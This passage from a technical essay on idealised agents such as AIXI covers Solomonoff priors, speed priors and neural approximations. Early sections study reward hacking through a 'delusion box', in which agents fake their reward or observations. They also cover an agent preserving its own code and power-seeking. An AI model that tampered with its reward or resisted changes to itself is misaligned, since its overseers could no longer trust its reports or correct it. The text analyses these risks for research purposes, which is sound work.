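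The reinforcement learner programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the world contains a delusion box, and $\bar r$ its average reward without using one. Relying on the box is worth at least P. Honest behaviour is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, if we generously assume a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

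$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an average of 0.7, that is 77%. The robot needed only 0.23% because it could try the button once and go back to tidying. This calculation instead compares relying on the box permanently with never using it.

A goal-seeking agent receives a single utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes 100 steps but three false observations would look like success, the agent uses the box when P is above $2^{-97}$, according to Ring and Orseau's formula. An agent that values correct predictions makes the box produce something predictable, such as endless zeros. Both agents then no longer observe the world. The reinforcement learner has to falsify only its reward, so it can keep watching for threats. If the world can also overwrite the agent's code, Ring and Orseau argue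 that under certain conditions the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

Their fourth agent seeks knowledge. It tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its prior by some future date, which means ruling out as many programs as it can. If it sets the delusion box to print zeros, every program that contains such a box predicts zeros, whatever lies behind the box. The zeros rule out none of these programs, so the agent learns nothing about the world behind the box. Genuine observations can rule some of them out, so the agent has a reason not to alter what it observes. Ring and Orseau argue only that a version that already knows its environment won't use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that their arguments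 about the other three agents are formal in style but aren't complete proofs.

The result for the knowledge-seeker also assumes that the box can't generate random observations, as Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, places three knowledge-seekers in a grid next to a tile that emits random symbols. Two of them value improbable percepts, and they watch the tile forever. If the tile has 1,024 equally likely symbols, each one carries ten bits of surprise, but the agent learns nothing more from them once it knows that the tile is random. The third agent values changes in its posterior, so it ignores the tile and explores. Ring and Orseau's agent also values improbable histories, so a box with a source of real randomness could attract it.

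### Utilities over histories

In the same paper where they question whether missing probability means death, Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function. This function assigns a number to each whole history of actions and percepts, so the percepts no longer have to include rewards. They make this change partly because Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators chose to give.

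The utility has to be continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a lever once, at any time t, for a total utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 1,000 gives 0.999, but waiting one more step always gives slightly more, and never pressing gives 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous utilities.

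They also have to decide what utility to assign to a history if a program stops printing partway through it. Suppose the utility is 1 if the robot's images show a tidy desk at step 100, and 0 otherwise. Tidying by hand succeeds with probability 0.7. If the robot uses a powerful vacuum cleaner, programs with 20% of the weight stop at step 50, and the others give success a probability of 0.85.

| Treatment of the missing 20% | Value of the vacuum cleaner | Better plan |
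|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 0.68 | By hand |
| Death at step 50, which the designers value at 0.5 | 0.78 | Vacuum cleaner |
| Ignore the programs that stop and rescale the rest | 0.85 | Vacuum cleaner |

Wyeth and Hutter express the first treatment as a Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that don't add up to one. This has the technical advantage that a program can approximate the resulting values from below if it can do the same for the utility and the probabilities. This approximation isn't always possible when designers assign their own values to histories that end.

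The general utility function gives designers more freedom, but it still takes a history of actions and percepts as its input. If it counts images of tidy desks, the robot can raise its utility by holding a photograph of a tidy desk in front of its lens, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker would program its delusion box.

### Finding the desk in the model

Hibbard's model-based utilities avoid rewarding the robot for putting a photograph in front of the lens. The agent infers a model of the world from its history and computes utility from the state of that model. After the robot puts the photograph there, the best models contain both a photograph and a messy desk, so the utility is low. Because the history determines which models the agent infers, utility is still a function of the history, and it fits within Wyeth and Hutter's framework if that function is continuous.

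A model-based utility needs a rule that finds the desk in the model and checks whether it is tidy. For the physics program, this is the same 5,000-bit rule that made the event program so long. AIXI's prior penalises that length, but here the designers supply the rule, so its length doesn't affect the odds. However, they have to write it for models they haven't seen. One program might represent the office as quantum fields, another as game-like objects, and a local model might predict the images without representing a desk at all. If the hybrid program stops simulating any room the robot has left and the physics program doesn't, both may still predict every image correctly, but only the physics program determines whether the desk is tidy while the robot is away.

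In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard grants that the approach needs an accurate model, but says that an agent without one would have simpler problems, like those of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply about models that predict badly, but it doesn't help with models that predict equally well and differ in content.

The agent could instead learn what to value. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals inform an agent about value rather than constitute it. The robot would then treat a button press as evidence about some hidden quantity, perhaps the tidiness of the desk. But the number of pulses in the wire is also a candidate for that quantity. When AIXI presses the button itself, the result refutes the event program, because the reward arrives without the event. For an agent that learns what to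 value, the event hypothesis survives, because it can treat the robot's own press as uninformative. Pressing the button therefore doesn't distinguish the two candidates, and if the prior favours the pulses by 4,700 bits, the robot will pursue pulses.

Cohen finds the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers people's goals from their recorded actions. The people may have acted to improve their lives, or to put human-like actions into the recording. He thinks an agent might find the second explanation implausible from the start, which would help, but whether it does depends on its prior.

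The knowledge-seeker that values changes in its posterior can compute those changes from the weights of the programs, so it doesn't have to find anything in the simulated world. Because its utility depends only on those weights, it can't be used to represent a preference about things in that world, such as a preference for tidy desks.

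## Predictors with limited running time

So far, programs could run for as long as they needed. A real robot has to compute its predictions on a finite machine, so its designers need a substitute for Solomonoff's prior. The substitute may give most of its weight to different programs than Solomonoff's prior does.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding up the weights of those that have printed x. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimate can rise and fall as slower programs add their weight, but it eventually converges. Leike and Hutter call a quantity limit computable if a program can approach it through successive guesses. They hold that any ideal for an agent should meet this standard, because otherwise it can't guide practical research.

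Ties between actions, as in the example of the robot at the junction, are one reason AIXI doesn't meet it by default. The other is that the original definition of value counts a reward only if the percepts never end. If an environment gives a reward of 1 and then stops, that reward adds nothing to the value. Evaluating a plan therefore requires determining which environments continue forever, and even a device that could tell whether any given program halts couldn't do that. On some reference machines, the problem remains even if an action within ε of the best is acceptable.

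Leike and Hutter solve this problem by counting each reward when it arrives. With this change, an agent that comes within ε of the best value is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon. But the result gives no bound on how long the algorithm's guesses take to settle, so a robot couldn't know when to act on one.

### A fixed limit on length and running time

The simplest substitute ignores every program that is too long or too slow. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define it as

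$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)} ,$$

where $U^s(p)$ is what the reference machine has printed after s steps and x has at most n symbols. As the three limits grow, the value approaches M(x).

In this version, L also limits the coin tosses a program can read, so no program fits a long noisy record. A variant that suits a camera better averages over predictors. These are programs of at most L bits that take the record so far and return probabilities for the next symbol within T steps. A predictor q of ℓ(q) bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. By the same reasoning as for dominance,

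$$\text{loss of the mixture}\;\le\;\text{loss of }q+\ell(q)$$

for every q within both limits. This is the original error bound with a smaller comparison class. The mixture does almost as well as the best short, fast predictor, but if the true source is too slow to be in the class, the errors no longer need to have a finite sum. Suppose the best fast model loses 0.0001 bits more per observed bit than the physics program. With a camera that sends ten million bits per second, the excess is 1,000 bits every second for as long as the camera runs.

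The cut-off makes prediction computable but not practical. With L at 50 bits and T at a million steps, there are up to $2^{51}$ programs to run, or about 2 × 10²¹ steps per prediction. A machine running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need more than half an hour for each bit of video. The simple local model from the robot example is 10,000 bits long, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ programs up to that length.

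### Why the simulated universe drops out

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Suppose a program updates each atom once every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, which is often enough to follow the vibrations of molecules. It then needs

$$10^{80}\times\frac{4\times10^{17}}{10^{-15}}=4\times10^{112}$$

updates. A machine with 10¹⁸ steps per second carries out about 3 × 10²⁵ steps in a year, so it falls short by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. Simulating a single room atom by atom is also too slow. A tonne of furniture contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, so one second of its history takes 10⁴⁴ updates.

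Any practical time limit therefore excludes all these simulations. The strongest remaining candidates are the game-like hybrids, which use solid objects and statistical rules for flames. A program can't derive everything from the laws within the limit, so it needs separate code for many phenomena. This removes much of the advantage that one short set of laws had over a collection of local rules.

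Whether this is a loss depends on what the predictor is for. Most sciences outside particle physics already work with approximations like these, and a robot that needs only good predictions can use them too. But when scientists compare two theories, they count the complexity of the theories, not the complexity of the shortcuts they use to work out the consequences. A time limit can exclude a true and simple theory only because it takes too long to run. The laws might still be part of a fast program that applies them to small samples, for example by simulating a few thousand molecules to work out how water flows and then using the result for a whole puddle.

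### The speed prior

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving programs less weight the longer they run, instead of setting a time limit. His speed prior comes from a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. Each program that prints x in phase i adds $2^{-i}\cdot2^{-\ell(p)}$ to the probability of x.

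Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, this amounts to the first formula below. They propose the second as an alternative:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)} .$$

The sums run over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print it. In both sums, doubling the running time halves a program's weight, so a program that takes t steps gets a penalty of $\log_2 t$ bits. Schmidhuber's version also counts the program's length twice.

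A weaker form of the error bound still holds. For any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the relative entropy between the source and $S_{Kt}$ grows at most in proportion to log n after n symbols, whereas with Solomonoff's prior it stays below a fixed limit. The growth comes from the time penalty, because printing a longer record takes longer. For a program that needs n² steps to print n symbols, the penalty reaches about 60 bits after a billion symbols. For deterministic sources of this kind, the number of wrong guesses also grows at most logarithmically, and Filan and colleagues prove the same for Schmidhuber's version. Their proof doesn't extend to random sources, because every coin toss a program reads also counts twice.

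Both priors are computable, but in the worst case Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time. Neither can be approximated to within a small fixed percentage in polynomial time. If one could, Putnam's diagonal construction would quickly generate a sequence on which the approximation gets every symbol wrong. A close approximation can't fail this way, because the sequence belongs to the class that the prior provably predicts well. On a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, computing Schmidhuber's prior also takes polynomial time.

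The speed prior penalizes a simulated universe much less than a cut-off does. The penalty for the simulation's running time is $\log_2(4\times10^{112})$, or about 374 bits, compared with 50 bits for a local model that runs for 10¹⁵ steps. If the local model loses 0.01 bits more than the physics program per observed bit, the physics program needs another 32,400 observed bits, or three milliseconds of video, to make up the 324-bit difference.

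This assumes that updating atoms one at a time gives accurate results. Simulating quantum mechanics may take far more work. Storing the joint state of just 300 two-state particles takes $2^{300}$ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, and each further particle doubles that count. If simulating 10⁸⁰ particles takes about $2^{10^{80}}$ steps, the penalty is 10⁸⁰ bits, and no camera could record enough video to make up for it. Under the speed prior, the conjecture about physics therefore depends on whether an ordinary computer can simulate our laws efficiently.

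### AIXItl and its proof search

Hutter's own computable agent, AIXItl, limits the length l and running time t of policies instead of environments. Each candidate policy is a program that returns an action and a rating of its own prospects in every cycle. The agent works as follows:

1. Before acting, it goes through all strings up to a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some candidate never overrates itself. This means that the candidate's rating never exceeds the weighted sum of rewards that AIXI's formula gives its behaviour.
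2. It discards proven candidates longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs the remaining candidates on the history for at most t steps each. A candidate that doesn't finish gets a rating of zero.
4. It takes the action of the candidate with the highest rating.

The proofs prevent a program from being selected merely because it outputs a huge rating for itself. They also exclude good policies that have no short proof. If one policy would earn 900 units but has no such proof, and another has a short proof that it will earn at least 100, AIXItl follows the second. Each cycle takes roughly $t\cdot2^l$ steps, and the initial search takes time exponential in the length of the proofs.

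AIXItl and cut-off induction exclude different environments, though people sometimes call cut-off induction AIXItl. The ratings in AIXItl refer to AIXI's full mixture, so a slow universe still counts if a short proof can establish what it outputs. Short proofs probably establish very little about a universe full of life.

### Inhabitants, and fast predictors with aims

A hard limit of T steps removes programs whose inhabitants steer the predictions if life in their universe takes more than T steps to evolve. Life almost certainly takes more steps to evolve than people could ever run. The speed prior gives much less protection. Suppose the inhabitants' universe runs for 10¹⁵⁰ steps, including their simulation of ours. The speed prior then penalizes their program by about 498 bits, which is far less than its 83,680-bit lead over the physics program in the earlier example.

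Even under a hard limit on running time, the best program might be an efficient learning algorithm, and some critics of cut-off induction worry that it could have aims of its own. A learning algorithm can be shorter than the model it ends up using, because it can find that model in the data instead of containing it. The reply that a predictor can't be shorter than a program it contains therefore doesn't rule out such an algorithm. Suppose the best fixed model takes 50,000 bits, while a learner takes 5,000 bits of code and loses 40,000 bits relative to that model before it predicts equally well. The learner's total is 45,000 bits, so it ends up with $2^{5{,}000}$ times the fixed model's weight.

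It is harder to explain where such a program would get aims. Evolution gave the inhabitants their aims without extra code, but a fast program has no time to simulate evolution. If the code for an aim takes 50 bits and doesn't improve predictions, the same program without that code has $2^{50}$ times the weight. Aims would matter only if the shortest learning algorithm included them, for instance because it plans how to use its limited time and the same planning code also pursues something else. Nobody has shown whether the shortest algorithm would include aims.

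The error bound can't rule this out, just as it can't rule out manipulation by inhabitants. A time limit blocks the known way for inhabitants to manipulate predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining programs are harmless.

### Agents on small games and grids

Implemented approximations use much smaller classes of hypotheses. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues presented MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces programs with trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. It uses context tree weighting to average over all trees up to a fixed depth without listing them. The agent plans by sampling possible futures at random and concentrating on the promising ones.

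MC-AIXI-CTW played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper once. Against this strategy, the opponent repeats rock in a quarter of all rounds, so the average gain is 1/4 per round, and MC-AIXI-CTW came close to that. It also learned a simplified form of poker but remained well short of perfect play in a version of Pac-Man that showed only part of the maze.

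The 2017 AIXIjs demonstration uses an even smaller class in some of its grid worlds, where each hypothesis puts the source of reward on a different tile. A ten-by-ten grid has at most 100 such hypotheses, so identifying the right one takes less than seven bits.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of AIXI's planning with learning. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies, updates the weights according to how well each policy predicts the agent's own actions, and uses the mixture to predict the agent's later actions. Under suitable assumptions, its value converges to AIXI's.

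### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the cut-off prior directly. They generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions, and ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. The networks were trained to predict each program's output, which was at most 256 symbols long and drawn from an alphabet of 17. A network that minimised its average loss perfectly would make the same predictions as the weighted average over the programs. They trained five kinds of network, in three sizes, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences.

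| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sequences from random trees like those in MC-AIXI-CTW | The largest Transformer matched the optimal predictor, and the largest LSTM came equally close or nearly so |
| 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, after training on them | The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Outputs of random programs | All networks had a lower loss than a loose limit calculated from the generating programs |
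| The 15 tasks, after training only on random programs | Transformers gained a little accuracy |
| Sequences of 1,024 symbols | Transformers failed, while LSTMs did best on the tree sequences |

The Transformer is the design used in today's large language models, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that reads symbols one at a time. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the Transformers failed because they had learned fixed codes for the first 256 positions and had not been trained on codes for later ones. A code for relative distance might have helped, so the failure may not be fundamental.

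The training set contained 64 million sequences, or about $2^{26}$. If a program of n bits is sampled with probability $2^{-n}$, any particular program much longer than 26 bits probably never appeared, and the network can predict that program's output only by generalising from shorter ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that designers can make useful programs more common without losing universality, and their adjustment increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. Making a program 137 times more likely is equivalent to shortening it by about seven bits, and the robot's physics program is 100,000 bits long.

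*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) describes the aim more generally. A model that has learned the mixture over some class of computations has a bounded excess loss on data from any source in that class, even if it has never seen such data. Training on a wider class extends the guarantee to more sources, but the guarantee holds only if the network has learned the mixture.

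Researchers disagree about whether language models trained on human text already approximate Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that a language model with a pseudorandom generator is a particular Turing machine, but this is weak evidence because the same is true of any program. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a network weights programs by $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Context tree weighting, for example, compresses some data optimally although it considers no programs beyond its trees. The objection also applies to *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which uses a network to approximate the best possible compression of abstract puzzles.

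### What a test score can show

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how badly a nearly perfect approximation can fail. Let η be the relative entropy, in bits, between the ideal mixture and the approximation. If we draw environments at random according to the prior, the approximation's squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η ln 2 on average. In a single environment μ, however, the error can be as large as a constant times

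$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)} .$$

The ideal predictor has only the first term. To show that the second term can occur, Li and Teng take a sequence whose opening has a very small probability q under the mixture. They replace the predictions for the next η/q symbols with coin tosses. This adds at most η to the relative entropy, because the opening is so unlikely under the mixture. With η at 0.01 and q at $2^{-30}$, the approximation guesses at random for more than ten million symbols in that environment, although its predictions remain excellent on average over all environments.

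A robot's world is such an environment. Its physics program has a prior weight of about $2^{-100{,}000}$, so a high average score on random programs guarantees almost nothing about predictions of the robot's camera input. The guarantee also depends on the reference machine. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to 20 bits, switching from one to the other can multiply η in the limit on error by as much as $4^{20}$, or about a trillion.

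Designers can avoid much of this by training on the data they care about. If a tenth of the training sequences come from robots' cameras, the term that depends on η grows only about tenfold for an average camera, however unlikely cameras are under the prior. This may explain why networks trained on human data do well on human tasks. It also means that their success comes from the choice of data and is little evidence of what Solomonoff's prior would predict.

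The existing tests also cannot settle whether most of the weight goes to physics-with-location programs. A sequence of 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17 contains at most 1,046 bits, whereas the physics program in the robot example needed nine million bits to overtake even the simple local model. A longer test could not settle the question either if a hybrid and a full simulation predicted equally well, because the loss depends only on the predictions.

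Agents' good results at poker or on a grid show that averaging over models and planning ahead work when the class includes a good model of the game. These games don't test the anvil or the motor cable, because the computer that runs the agent is outside the game. No move can damage that computer, and no part of the game computes the agent's next move. To test those cases, experimenters would have to put the agent's own hardware within its reach.
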